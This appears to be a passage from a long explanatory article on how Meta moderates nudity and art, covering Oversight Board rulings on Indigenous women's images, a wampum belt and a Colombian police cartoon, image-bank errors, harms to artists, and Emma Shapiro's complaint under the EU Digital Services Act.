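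Nude photographs fall outside the art exception, but Meta sometimes leaves them up. Meta (2023) described how a British art institution posted a well-known photographer's pictures of a man running naked. The pictures broke the policy, but Meta let adults see them behind a warning screen because it thought the public interest outweighed the risk of harm. An unknown photographer with similar pictures would be much less likely to get such an exception, because Meta's ordinary reviewers can't grant it.

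The exception also doesn't cover digital nudes, such as a nude drawn on a tablet, but Meta apparently once allowed them. Older versions of the rule in its change log ban images of "real nude adults" and restrict digital pictures only if they show sexual activity.

Meta tightened the policy on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had allowed nudity in real-world art and in pictures of famine and war crimes without a label or an age limit. It now labels both and hides them from minors. It also raised the minimum age from 16 to 18 for near-nudity, such as see-through clothing, and for pictures that focus on breasts or buttocks. A later edit, undated in the log, limited images relating to gender confirmation surgery to adults, where previously they had needed only a label.

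### The Oversight Board

Much of what outsiders know about how Meta applies this policy comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review some of its moderation decisions. In 2023 the Board had 22 members, including academics, journalists and human rights advocates, and worked independently of the company, according to The New York Times' *Meta's oversight board calls for overhaul of nude photo standards* (2023). Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes their post or refuses to remove someone else's, and Meta can refer difficult cases, but the Board chooses which cases to hear. Five members prepare each decision, and a majority of the whole Board has to approve it.

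Meta must obey the Board's ruling on a particular post, and it applies the ruling to identical posts in the same context where it can. When the Board makes recommendations about Meta's rules, Meta only has to consider them and reply publicly within 60 days. The Board can therefore restore a photograph but can't change the rule under which Meta removed it. The Board can also question Meta about its unpublished guidelines, and it quotes some of them in its decisions.

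### Four posts and what happened to them

The Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) ruled on four posts that showed bare-chested women in non-sexual settings. Although none were posted as art, the decision matters to artists because it describes in unusual detail how pictures move through Meta's system and what can happen when a picture breaks the written rule but seems harmless.

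In July 2024, an Instagram user, apparently a tourist, posted a photograph of two Himba women in traditional dress. The Himba live in northern Namibia, where women may go bare-chested. A nudity classifier removed the photograph. When the user appealed, a human reviewer confirmed the removal.

The second post, from the same month, was a short video of a Himba man dancing, with bare-chested Himba women in the background. The classifier flagged it for human review, but it wasn't a priority, so it stayed up. When its views or interactions increased, the classifier flagged it again, and this time a reviewer removed it. The user appealed and lost.

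A Brazilian political party posted the third picture in March 2023. It showed women of the Yanomami, who live in the Amazon rainforest, and the text praised the government's efforts against illegal mining on their land. One user reported the post, and a classifier for graphic violence later flagged it. A reviewer then removed it for nudity. The party contacted someone it knew at Meta, and the company's policy experts restored the post.

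In May 2023, a German newspaper promoted an article on Facebook with a picture of a bare-chested woman holding a child. The article was about an American journalist's visit to a Mayan village in Mexico and what she thought of the parenting there. The woman in the picture wasn't Mayan. She seems to have belonged to the Karo people of Ethiopia, and the newspaper apparently got the picture from a photo agency. A user reported the post and two reviewers agreed that it broke the nudity rule, but Meta's specialists let it stay.

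| Post | Account had extra review? | Meta's final decision | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himba women, photograph | No | Remove | Restore |
| Himba dance, video | No | Remove | Restore |
| Yanomami women, political party | Yes | Allow as newsworthy | Leave up |
| Karo woman, German newspaper | Yes | Allow under the "spirit of the policy" | Remove |

All four posts showed female nipples, and none fitted a published exception. Removing the Himba posts therefore followed the published rule, so the complaint, like the one about the painter's tablet drawing, is about a rule error. But Meta also had unpublished guidelines for such pictures, and the Board concluded that under those guidelines both Himba posts should have stayed up. A user who read only the public policy would not have known about this stronger argument for an appeal.

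### Why only the party and the newspaper kept their posts

Meta has two ways to allow a post that breaks its rules. Under the newsworthiness allowance, it weighs the public interest in a post against the risk of harm, a process it has explained publicly. Under the "spirit of the policy" allowance, it can keep up a post that breaks the literal wording of a rule if removing it would go against the rule's purpose and the company's values.

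The criteria for that second allowance are confidential, but the Board quoted some of them. For Indigenous nudity, Meta's specialists consider whether the nudity belongs to a group's customs and is socially acceptable there. They also get advice from regional teams and check for danger to the people in the picture.

Ordinary reviewers, who handle most posts, can't apply either allowance and aren't instructed to pass on posts that might qualify. A post has to reach Meta's policy teams another way, most easily through cross-check, a programme that gives the posts of selected accounts additional review. The party and the newspaper were in it. The users who posted the images of Himba women were not, and nobody sent their posts to the policy teams before Meta removed them. A Himba woman who posted a picture of herself from an ordinary account would have been in the same position as the tourist.

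Cross-check wasn't always enough, since Meta restored the Yanomami picture only after the party used its contact. Meta acknowledged to the Board that handling allowances this way can lead to unequal enforcement.

The Board had already recommended letting users who meet published criteria apply for cross-check protection. Meta declined, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list it updated in August 2026. A photographer whose permitted pictures Meta keeps removing therefore can't apply, though Meta could still add the photographer to cross-check.

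### Consent and privacy

Meta's main argument for removing the Himba posts was that nothing showed the women had agreed to have their images shared. The users were private individuals from outside the community, and Meta thought they had posted mostly for personal reasons rather than to raise awareness. It also saw a greater risk that viewers would sexualise the women. Meta concluded that the risks to the women's privacy and dignity outweighed the value of the posts.

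Someone whose nude picture spreads without permission can rarely get it back. Surveys cited by the UN's expert on violence against women found that 90% of those harmed this way are women. A visitor with a camera may not ask permission, or may not explain where the picture will end up.

But Meta was inconsistent about what counts as a sign of consent. It assumed the Karo woman had consented because a newspaper had posted her picture, even though it appeared with a story about people on another continent. It found no sign of likely consent in the Yanomami picture, although those women faced the camera and seemed aware of it. The Himba women also looked straight at the camera, and other photographs in the same post showed them with the user. The dancers were performing in public, and the user seems to have filmed them from close by.

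The Oversight Board treated these details, combined with Himba custom, as implied consent. It admitted that agreeing to a photograph doesn't always mean agreeing to its publication, and the women may not have expected strangers to see it on Instagram. Still, the evidence was better than what Meta had accepted from the newspaper.

An art photographer can often offer much stronger evidence of consent, such as a release form signed by the model. This makes no difference under Meta's policy, which has no exception for nude photographs of consenting adults. Meta can reasonably answer that it couldn't check millions of forms, and that people could forge them.

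### The human-rights test

The Board assessed Meta's decisions against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The treaty binds states, not companies, but Meta promised in 2021 to respect human rights in line with United Nations principles for business. The Board therefore asks the three questions that a state would have to answer if it restricted someone's speech.

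The first, called legality, is whether people can find and understand the rule. The Board thought the ban on female nipples was clear enough but was less satisfied with the allowances, because users can't predict how Meta will apply guidelines they aren't permitted to read.

The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, which under the treaty can only be protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The Board agreed that Meta's policy could protect the privacy of people in nude pictures, which falls under other people's rights. Meta had also mentioned the "sensitivities of users", which isn't on the treaty's list; the nearest item is public morals.

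The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, says that restrictions to protect morals must rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition", because ideas of morality come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions. Otherwise, followers of the strongest tradition could suppress any expression they disapproved of. The Board added that governments have misused public morals to violate the rights of vulnerable groups.

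A rule against female nipples but not male ones treats women's breasts as sexual. Experts consulted by the Board said the Himba don't see nudity as inherently sexual and connect it with their identity and spiritual life. In its 2023 update, Meta reported that under the same rule it had removed a photograph of a naked Jain saint posted by a state legislator in India.

But the single-tradition principle isn't enough on its own to reject Meta's rule. Many cultures disapprove of public nudity, so Meta could say that its rule draws on several traditions, though it hasn't relied on that defence. In an earlier case, it told the Board that its policy was not ultimately based on public morals, because standards of nudity differ so much between cultures. Yet the policy opens with the explanation that some people may be sensitive to nudity, "particularly due to cultural background or age". It's hard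 to see how this differs from a concern for morals, at least when the sensitivity comes from cultural background.

Most of the Board avoided this problem by focusing on privacy. A minority wanted to reject user sensitivity as a justification unless Meta clearly meant to protect public morals, and they thought Meta hadn't shown that it did. They pointed out that freedom of speech includes speech that people find unpleasant or offensive.

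The last part of the test, necessity and proportionality, requires that a restriction serve its aim, interfere with expression as little as possible, and not do more harm than the aim justifies. The Board found that removing the Himba posts failed this part, since the women appeared to have consented and nothing in the posts demeaned them. It also objected to the rule as a whole, because a complete ban covers every picture of a bare-chested Indigenous woman going about her day or taking part in politics, including those she posts herself.

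### The disagreement about the Karo woman

A majority of the Board wanted the German newspaper's picture of the Karo woman removed. The article was about the Maya, who have no custom of going bare-chested, so the majority thought the picture misrepresented her culture and harmed her privacy and dignity. They also thought the newspaper had probably known she wasn't Mayan, and they worried about nudity being used as clickbait.

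The minority would have left it up. They argued that nudity is customary among the Karo, who have often allowed people to photograph them, and that this creates a presumption of consent. They saw no evidence of bad motives. In their view, the newspaper had trusted a photo agency in good faith, and the mix-up was minor.

The minority has the better argument about privacy. If the article had been about Karo parents, the majority would presumably have allowed the same picture, although just as many strangers would have seen the woman's body. The difference is whether the article represented her culture accurately. Misrepresenting someone's culture can hurt them, but a nudity rule is an awkward way to deal with it, since the newspaper could have misled its readers just as badly with a clothed photograph of the same woman.

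### Meta's answer to the recommendation

The Board asked Meta to publish its existing exception, so that the public policy would allow images of bare-chested Indigenous women where that is an accepted custom and the image doesn't misrepresent it. Only Meta's specialists would apply the exception. If it were public, users would know what to argue on appeal, but a classifier could still remove another tourist's photograph.

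The Board also suggested that ordinary reviewers learn to escalate likely cases, using clues such as hashtags, location, body paint, jewellery and feathers. These clues would help some women more than others, since a reviewer in another country might not distinguish a woman without body paint or jewellery from any other topless woman. The Board's proposal to give Indigenous communities their own way to contest mistakes could help, because those communities would know what the clues miss.

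Meta told the Board that any new exception would be difficult to apply with its current technology. The Board replied that Meta already has to distinguish topless protesters from other topless people, and that Indigenous expression deserves the same effort.

In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta agreed to restore both Himba posts and remove the newspaper's post within seven days. It was less definite about the recommendation, saying in August 2025 that it would "explore updates" to the public policy and classifying its response as "Assessing Feasibility". The classification was the same a year later, and in November 2026 the policy still had no such exception.

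Meta said that every case involves nuance and that sensitivities vary across cultures. That is a good reason to leave the decisions to specialists, as the Board had also recommended, but a poor reason to keep the exception out of the public policy. Meta has also been slow to explain the "spirit of the policy" allowance in general. It agreed in May 2023 to do so in its public rules, but still listed the work as in progress in August 2026.

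### The rulings of 2021 and 2023

The Board's first nudity case involved a simpler classifier error. Facebook, as Meta was then called, had removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms even though its rules allowed the post. The company then restored it, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board Selects Case on Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2020), and the Board confirmed in January 2021 that it should stay up. The Board recommended that the software get better at reading text placed over images, and Meta improved how Instagram recognises posts about breast cancer.

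The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) concerned two Instagram posts by an American couple who are transgender and non-binary. Both showed bare chests with the nipples covered, and the captions asked for donations towards surgery. Meta eventually removed both posts under its rule against sexual solicitation, apparently because they showed breasts and linked to a fundraising page. Meta admitted the removals were a mistake after the Board took the case.

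Reviewers cleared the first post after three different users reported it, but another reviewer removed it after a fourth report. Software sent the second post to reviewers three times. The first two reviewers cleared it and the third removed it. This is a general problem, because posts that reviewers leave up can be reviewed again, while removal takes effect at once. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly removing a permitted picture, and their errors are independent, the picture has a 34% chance of being removed within four reviews. People who dislike an artist's work can exploit this by reporting it repeatedly.

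The Board also criticised the nudity rule itself. Reviewers had to consider at least 18 internal guidance factors about nipples and the exceptions for them, and they had to judge the sex and sometimes the gender identity of the person in the picture. If a person looked female and the context was unclear, reviewers had to "default to female" and apply the stricter rule. As with Tumblr's "female-presenting nipples", two nearly identical chests could get different treatment. As it had in an earlier case about a wampum belt, an Indigenous artwork, the Board said that Meta had to consider how its mistakes affected particular groups.

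The Board recommended that Meta conduct a full human rights assessment involving people from different cultures, then set clear criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender. Its members disagreed about the criteria. Some wanted a rule that didn't distinguish between the sexes. Others doubted that Meta could catch intimate pictures shared without consent under such a rule, or thought that human rights law permits the distinction if there are good reasons for it.

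Meta agreed only to "focused internal human rights due diligence". It argued that allowing all nudity would endanger people's privacy and dignity, and that women and non-binary people might suffer most. It also said its long list of exceptions came from trying to separate medical, artistic and political nudity from other kinds. Meta has a point, since a shorter rule would probably have fewer exceptions for art. By August 2026, it had marked the recommendation as partly implemented and complete, although the policy still banned female nipples but not male ones.

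The Board had also told Meta in 2023 that age limits and warning screens could often achieve its aims without removing posts. Meta introduced more of both in May 2025, but it applied them to paintings and sculptures that it had previously shown without restriction, and it continued to remove nude photographs.

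## A wampum belt and a police cartoon removed in error

Meta removed the images of Himba women because its published rule banned them. In each of two earlier cases, Meta removed an artwork that its rules allowed and then rejected the user's appeal. Both removals therefore count as classifier errors, although people made some of the wrong decisions. The works were an Indigenous artist's belt about the forced schooling of Indigenous children and a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and each quoted or depicted something to condemn it.

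### The belt and its title

Wampum belts are a North American Indigenous art form in which makers weave shells into images that record stories and agreements. In August 2021, an artist posted a picture of a new belt on Facebook with an explanation. According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt*, news from Kamloops, British Columbia, had inspired the work. In May, leaders of the Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school there. At least 150,000 Indigenous children went through Canada's residential schools, and a national commission concluded that at least 4,100 of them died while attending.

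The belt is titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", a phrase from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first US federal boarding school for Native Americans. It summed up the schools' aim of erasing the children's culture. The artist named parts of the belt "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home", apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors, and wrote that its only purpose was to raise awareness. According to the case description in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-012-FB-UA*, the artist also explained that storytellers once carried such belts from village to village, and that belts now travel through exhibitions and social media.

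Meta's hate speech policy banned violent speech against people because of their race or ethnicity, and Meta told the Board that "Kill the Indian" was speech of this kind. But the policy also let people repeat someone else's hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness of it, as long as they made their intention clear. The policy had no separate exception for art, so a reviewer had to decide what the artist meant by the words.

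### Two classifiers and two reviewers

Two classifiers flagged the artist's post of the belt the day after it went up, though no user had reported it. One analysed the content and had low confidence that it broke the rule. The other used contextual signals to predict that many people might see it. Because hate speech does more harm when it spreads, Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer.

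A hypothetical example shows why a company might do this. If a post has a 20% chance of being hate speech and 50,000 people will see it, leaving it up exposes an average of 10,000 people to hate speech. For a post with a 90% chance and 100 viewers, the average is only 90, so the first post deserves attention sooner even though it is less likely to be hate speech. But the Board pointed out that powerful art against hatred also tends to spread. An artist whose work moves many people therefore faces more scrutiny than one whom nobody notices, which would matter less if the reviewers made few mistakes.

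A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed the belt as hate speech the same day. By then it had more than 4,000 views and 50 shares. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region made the same decision. The first classifier's result had been uncertain, so in this case the software was closer to the right answer than the reviewers were.

Meta's reviewers don't record their reasons, and the company couldn't tell the Board why the mistake had happened twice. The Board suggested that the reviewers might have had too little time or training, or known little about the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. It also found a problem in Meta's unpublished guidance. In it, Meta told reviewers to lean towards removing hateful words when the intent was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of intent might not be enough. As far as the Board knew, Meta had no guidance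 on judging intent in art that quotes such words.

Meta said a reviewer didn't need to know the history, because the artist had stated the purpose in the post. If so, the guidance or a hurried reading is a more likely explanation for the removal than ignorance of Pratt, but nobody can check because the reasons weren't recorded.

An appeal works best when the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If each reviewer independently misjudged one in ten posts like this, both would be wrong only once in a hundred. But the two reviewers had the same instructions and read the same post, so whatever misled the first could easily mislead the second. Meta also didn't tell the second reviewer that the artist had appealed or that a colleague had removed the post, because it thought knowing either fact would bias the review. This keeps the second reviewer from deferring to the first, but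 it also gives them no reason to take extra care.

The Board asked Meta to test whether reviewers do better when they know they are handling an appeal and can read the user's explanation. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it had already studied this. In a June 2018 experiment, people contesting a decision for a second time could write an explanation in a text box, and reviewers knew that the post had already been reviewed. Only 2% of what people wrote supported reversing the decision. Many people vented their anger or objected to the rules themselves. A second experiment, in December 2020, added a menu of reasons for appealing and suggested that extra context could change some outcomes.

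The artist would probably have gained little from a text box, because the explanation was already in the post. Minority Rights Group, a charity that commented on the case, proposed that moderators look at a user's earlier posts to see whether the user identifies as Indigenous. That might have helped here, but it would take reviewers longer and would not help an Indigenous artist with a new account.

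Meta restored the picture on 27 August, after the Board had selected the case. The company didn't notify the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the notification.

### How an image bank works

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon that imitates the crest of Colombia's national police. Three uniformed figures raise their batons over someone lying on the ground, with blood beneath the person's head and a book and pencil nearby. The motto reads "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A Facebook user posted the cartoon in September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing. Meta removed it sixteen months later, when it had three views and no reports.

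Meta found the cartoon with an image bank, which it calls a Media Matching Service bank. When reviewers decide that an image belongs in a bank, software converts it into a string of data called a hash and compares this with the hashes of other images on Facebook and Instagram. If two hashes match, the software takes whatever action Meta has set for that bank, such as deleting the post or adding a warning screen. Some banks contain permitted images, which the software leaves alone. The software can check new uploads only or search old posts too, which is how a picture from 2020 could be removed in 2022.

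Unlike a classifier, an image bank only recognises pictures that someone has already judged, so it repeats that person's decision, right or wrong. This works well for images of child abuse, which are illegal whoever posts them, and it saves reviewers from looking at the same image again. It works much less well for pictures whose meaning depends on the words around them. If Meta banked a racist poster, the software could also delete a historian's post that included the poster to condemn it.

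The cartoon broke no rule in any context that the Board considered, so it wasn't a difficult case of this kind. Meta said that a reviewer had mistakenly added it to a bank for criminal organisations, but also that two reviewers have to agree before an image enters a bank under that policy. The Board's decision doesn't establish whether two people made the same mistake, as with the belt, or the safeguard failed in some other way.

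When the user appealed, Meta kept the cartoon down but changed the reason, saying that it broke the rule on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that this was wrong too. Its rule on graphic violence didn't cover cartoons, though it might have seemed the obvious one to apply.

### Why 210 successful appeals didn't correct the bank

The bank also removed other people's copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and in 210 cases (98%) reviewers decided that the post was allowed. The cartoon still stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

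An appeal decided only what happened to one post, and none of the 210 successful appeals automatically removed the image from the bank. Meta had a system that looked for banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team around the time this user's post was removed. A month later, nobody had reviewed the cartoon and removed it from the bank. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for doing so. Meta said some delay was normal but couldn't say when it would have acted.

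The user whose case reached the Board was presumably among the five who lost their appeals, since the 210 who won had their posts back and had little reason to go further. If Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, the Board might never have heard of the cartoon, and the bank might have deleted it for longer.

People who didn't appeal also lost their posts, and some received strikes or lost features. Meta reversed these penalties only after the Board had selected the case. Meta told the Board how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it wouldn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. The Board said only that the number was significant even for a company of Meta's size. If one person in ten appealed, the total would be about 2,150, but the actual share who appealed could be very different.

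The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images when many people appeal and win, set a time limit for removing mistakes from banks, and publish how often it banks permitted images under each policy.

Meta accepted the first two in part. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* described an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops a bank from acting on an image after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of all appeals. Staff then review the image again. Some established banks already flagged images with many appeals within 48 hours, and Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker.

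This would have helped people who posted the cartoon later more than those who had posted it earlier, because a bank that searches old posts can delete many copies before anyone has decided the first appeal. Meta would also need to restore those copies without waiting for each owner to complain, as it eventually did with the cartoon.

Meta refused to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That is true of some mistakes, but here the later step was the appeal, and 210 successful appeals left the original error in place. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, also told the Board that Meta had published little information about the bank (CDT, 2022).

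Meta seems to have made some progress since then. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation on time limits as complete. The Board has also asked for a warning system for symbols associated with dangerous organisations, and cited the one Meta created after the cartoon case as a model.

### The accuracy assessment that left out art

Two cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes. The Board picks a handful of the appeals it receives, which numbered more than 250,000 in a single quarter according to Tech Newsday's *Meta paid more attention to the oversight board in the third quarter*. It also chooses cases for what they might reveal, and took the cartoon partly to examine image banks. It said errors like the belt's removal might be rare. Freemuse, a group that defends artistic freedom, told the Board that it had documented at least 81 instances of social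 media and film streaming platforms censoring artists in 2020, but a count of known incidents doesn't give a rate either.

Meta could have measured the error rate. In the belt decision, the Board asked it to test how accurately its reviewers apply the hate speech allowances that protect art and posts about human rights violations, and whether they do worse with posts from regions other than their own. The Board also asked Meta to publish a summary of the results.

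Meta already measured its accuracy on hate speech in general, but a good overall figure can hide bad results for art. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 980 are hate speech and 20 are artworks condemning it. Their precision is 98%, but if those 20 were the only such artworks they reviewed, they wrongly removed all of them.

In January 2022, Meta explained why the test would be difficult. Its reviewers marked a post as allowed without saying why, so the company had no ready collection of posts it had left up under an allowance. Specialists would have to assemble one and agree on the correct label for each post. Meta also said it could test the allowances only as a whole, because it had no category for art. These difficulties are real, but Meta had told the Board that it already measured false positives against expert reviewers' decisions, so using specialists' labels as a standard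 wasn't new to it.

In May, Meta (2022) still planned to record which allowances applied and expected to finish the assessment by the end of the year. In August, Meta (2022) declared the work complete after a different experiment, in which it gave 20 hate speech samples to reviewers at five sites and collected 3,000 responses. Accuracy varied by no more than about five percentage points, and the differences between sites weren't statistically significant.

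The experiment partly answered the question about location, but it didn't test the allowances. Meta said that asking reviewers to record why a post was acceptable would take too long and produce unreliable data. The 3,000 responses concerned only 20 posts, and Meta didn't say whether any of them showed art. The samples came from a single unnamed market with a lot of hate speech, so the result can't show whether reviewers in Asia understand Indigenous art from North America. Meta described its precision on hate speech as consistently very high but gave the figure only to the Board, in confidence.

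In a later list of its recommendations, the Oversight Board called Meta's response "somewhat comprehensive" and counted the recommendation as implemented through published information. That seems generous, since Meta published nothing about how accurately it moderates art.

Since 2021, Meta has changed how it finds posts, and its report on the second half of 2025 described a company-wide move from automated detection towards user reports. Nobody reported the belt, so a system that relied on user reports would probably have left it up. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement, which could bring back more automatic flagging. In a later case, the Board asked Meta to publish the results of its internal accuracy checks on hate speech. Meta still listed that work as in progress in its report on late 2025.

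## What removal does to artists, and one artist's legal complaint

Meta eventually restored the posts showing the wampum belt and the cartoon. But an exhibition may have closed by the time a post comes back, and some artists never regain their accounts.

In *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024) held semi-structured interviews with 14 visual artists who had experienced censorship online. They asked how removals and reduced reach had affected the artists professionally, emotionally, financially and artistically, and concluded that the impact was significant. They called on platforms to treat art as a special case, explain their decisions and give artists a way to contest them.

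Fourteen interviews can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are. The study also had no comparison group, because platforms had censored everyone in it. If an artist's sales fell after a removal, the removal may have been the cause, but so may a weak art market or a change in Instagram's recommendations. Artists who barely noticed a removal also have less reason to talk to researchers about it. The same problem affects an online survey by the research group, which ELLIS Alicante's *Art Censorship on Social Media* invites censored artists to fill in. (The group says Facebook is shadow-banning that page too.)

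A stronger study would follow similar artists over time and compare the sales of those who had posts removed with the sales of those who didn't.

### Lost income and altered work

Kit King, a Canadian painter with more than 347,000 Instagram followers, told the Center for Art Law in 2019 that the platforms had removed every post promoting one of her solo shows and temporarily banned her. Nobody came to the show, and a successful appeal a month later would not have changed that. King lost eight months of work and the thousands of dollars she had spent shipping the paintings to another country.

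King says she never broke the guidelines. Instagram allowed nudity in photographs of paintings at the time, so if she is right, the removals were classifier errors. Software may have mistaken her hyper-realistic paintings for photographs, which would fit the pattern in tests of public classifiers.

Fame helps artists when platforms remove their work or accounts. In April 2019, Instagram deactivated the account of Betty Tompkins, an American pioneer of feminist art, after she posted an explicit painting from 1969 that belongs to the Centre Pompidou in Paris. Instagram restored the account after she filed a report and her followers complained in large numbers. An artist with 300 followers couldn't have organised a protest of that size. Alphachanneling, an artist who had more than 819,000 followers and lost posts about once a month, kept a second account in reserve.

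Some artists change their pictures to avoid removal. King covered parts of her nude paintings with black bars and blurring, but the platforms still removed them. *‘Precarious, exhausting, and unfair’* (Waite, 2025) describes artists who scribble over a nipple, put an emoji on a bare bottom or make less erotic work to begin with. The film-maker Erika Lust warns that an Instagram account "can vanish in an instant" and advises artists to keep backups and build mailing lists.

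Self-censorship is hard to count because removal figures don't include pictures that artists never post. It can also make moderation look better. Suppose 1,000 artists each post one permitted nude a month, and the platform wrongly removes a tenth of these pictures, or 100. If half the artists stop posting nudes, the same classifier and rule will produce only 50 mistakes a month, but the public will see 450 nudes instead of 900.

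Asking people directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because they disagree about what counts as censorship. PEN America's *The Censorship Horizon* surveyed 95 directors of American art museums in the summer of 2024 about exhibitions, not social media. Nearly 65% had at some point felt pressure to leave out an exhibition or an artwork. Asked whether it is censorship to remove a work because it may not be appropriate for children, 49% said yes and 51% said no. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, describes a grey area between self-censorship and curation. An artist who crops a photograph before posting it may be in that grey area too, since they may also like the crop better.

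### Museums that went elsewhere

Platforms have removed museums' posts as well. In 2017, Facebook censored a photograph of the Venus of Willendorf, a limestone figurine about 30,000 years old that belongs to Vienna's Natural History Museum. In 2021, Vienna's tourist board opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography, to show nudes from the city's museums.

The museums' move to OnlyFans drew attention to the problem, but the site was a poor substitute for Instagram. People have to subscribe to see the art, so someone who has never heard of Schiele is unlikely to come across his work there. Joining a pornography site can also make headlines for a city's museums, but it may just make an unknown painter look like a pornographer.

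The Tom of Finland Foundation looks after the work of an artist famous for his drawings of muscular, highly sexual men. Its creative director, Richard Villani, told Waite that Instagram had recently removed a picture of the foundation's art festival that had been online for two or three years. Villani didn't know whether someone had reported it or software had found it. He also said the foundation's account was permanently shadow-banned. After he explained the term to the photographer Nick Knight, the two collaborated on a 2024 exhibition called *Shadow-Ban*, which showed works that Instagram would have removed.

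### Don't Delete Art

Many censored artists have turned to the campaign Don't Delete Art. Artists at Risk Connection's *Don't Delete Art* dates the campaign's launch to 19 May 2020, when the pandemic had closed galleries and artists depended on social media more than usual. The founding groups included the National Coalition Against Censorship, Article 19 and Freemuse. They began with an online gallery of works that platforms had banned or restricted. Its curators included artists who had often lost posts.

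The campaign wants platforms to change, but it also helps artists work within the current rules. The photographer Spencer Tunick, one of the curators, told PEN America that artists couldn't "just wait for the platforms to catch up" and had to reach their audiences within the existing guidelines. This is sensible advice for an artist with an upcoming show, but following it can mean altering the work.

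The Don't Delete Art campaign asks companies to involve artists in designing fairer moderation. In 2023, it published a manifesto that had more than 800 signatories at launch, according to *Don't delete art! Project documenting censorship on social media launches manifesto* (Dawson, 2023).

The campaign is also a major source of evidence. It supplied the censored works for the classifier test by Riccio and colleagues, who wrote that they had not experienced such censorship themselves and that the partnership was essential to their understanding. Arts Help describes campaign figures published in a 2024 Freemuse report. Most of the cases involved nudity, but removals of social and political art had risen significantly, and some platforms had mistaken art against hate speech for hate speech, as Meta did with the wampum belt. The artists in these cases sought out the campaign, so a rise in cases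 could reflect more censorship or a better-known campaign.

### Emma Shapiro's account

Emma Shapiro, the campaign's editor-at-large, is an American artist and journalist who lives in Spain. According to York, who interviewed her for EFF, Shapiro mostly uses her own body and image in her art, and regular censorship of that work led her to advocate for free expression.

In 2017, Shapiro began a project called *Exposure Therapy* to protest the treatment of female nipples as pornographic and male ones as harmless. Women and other people who present as female send her photographs of their nipples, which she turns into stickers that people around the world put up in public places. In 2018, she opened an Instagram account for the project, @nipeople.

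In December 2025, according to Dawson (2026) in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, Shapiro posted a short video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. Meta suspended her account, citing its rules on "account integrity". She appealed through the app with a single click, but it gave her no space to explain. The next day, 8 December, Meta permanently deleted the account.

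Her lawyers come from Avant-Garde Lawyers, an organisation that supports censored and persecuted artists. They say the notice mentioned no conduct that usually falls under account integrity, such as spam, impersonation, automated activity or attempts to evade enforcement.

If Meta had cited its nudity rule instead, Shapiro would have had something to argue. A printed sticker on a pole could arguably qualify for the exception for "real-world art". The privacy argument Meta used for the Himba pictures is also weaker here, because the people in the photographs sent them in to be displayed. A sticker that shows only a nipple gives a reviewer little evidence of whether it is a man's or a woman's. Meta's old guidance to "default to female", a practice Shapiro's project criticises, would have decided that question against her.

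Meta didn't respond when Dawson asked about the case, so its reasons are unknown. The video may have been only the last of several violations. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking its rules, and an account devoted to photographs of female nipples would collect strikes quickly. In that case the deletion might have followed Meta's rules, but the notice should still have given Shapiro that reason.

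Dawson writes that account deletions have increased since Meta began using AI in place of human reviewers, but gives no figures. Meta admitted in 2025 that a technical error had deleted some Facebook groups, but denied wider problems with its moderation. Asked about other removals, a Meta spokesperson told The Capitol Forum that the company does "sometimes make mistakes" and lets people appeal (*EU Rules Aimed to Help Users Fight Platform Censorship*, 2026).

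### What European law gives an artist

Shapiro's complaint relies on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. The law regulates how a platform may enforce its own rules, but it doesn't give artists a right to post nudes on Instagram. Four of its articles matter most to the complaint.

Article 14 requires a platform's terms and conditions to explain its restrictions in clear language, including any use of software to enforce them. The platform must enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. Shapiro's lawyers argue that Meta failed to do this when it imposed its most severe penalty. Meta could have removed the video, labelled it or suspended the account for a week, and it would have to explain why none of these was enough. As worded, the proportionality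 requirement covers how a platform applies and enforces its restrictions, so it is much less clear that a regulator could use it to strike down the ban on female nipples itself. Shapiro objects to that rule, but her complaint is about how Meta treated her account.

**Article 17** requires a statement of reasons. If a platform removes a post, shows it to fewer people, or suspends or closes an account for breaking its rules, it has to tell the user:

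- what it has done, and for how long
- the facts behind the decision
- whether it used software to find the content or make the decision
- which rule the user broke, and why the content breaks it
- how to contest the decision

The words "account integrity" name a rule at most. If the notice contained no more than the lawyers describe, the objection to it looks like the strongest part of the complaint. A regulator could settle that objection by reading the notice, without deciding whether the stickers are art.

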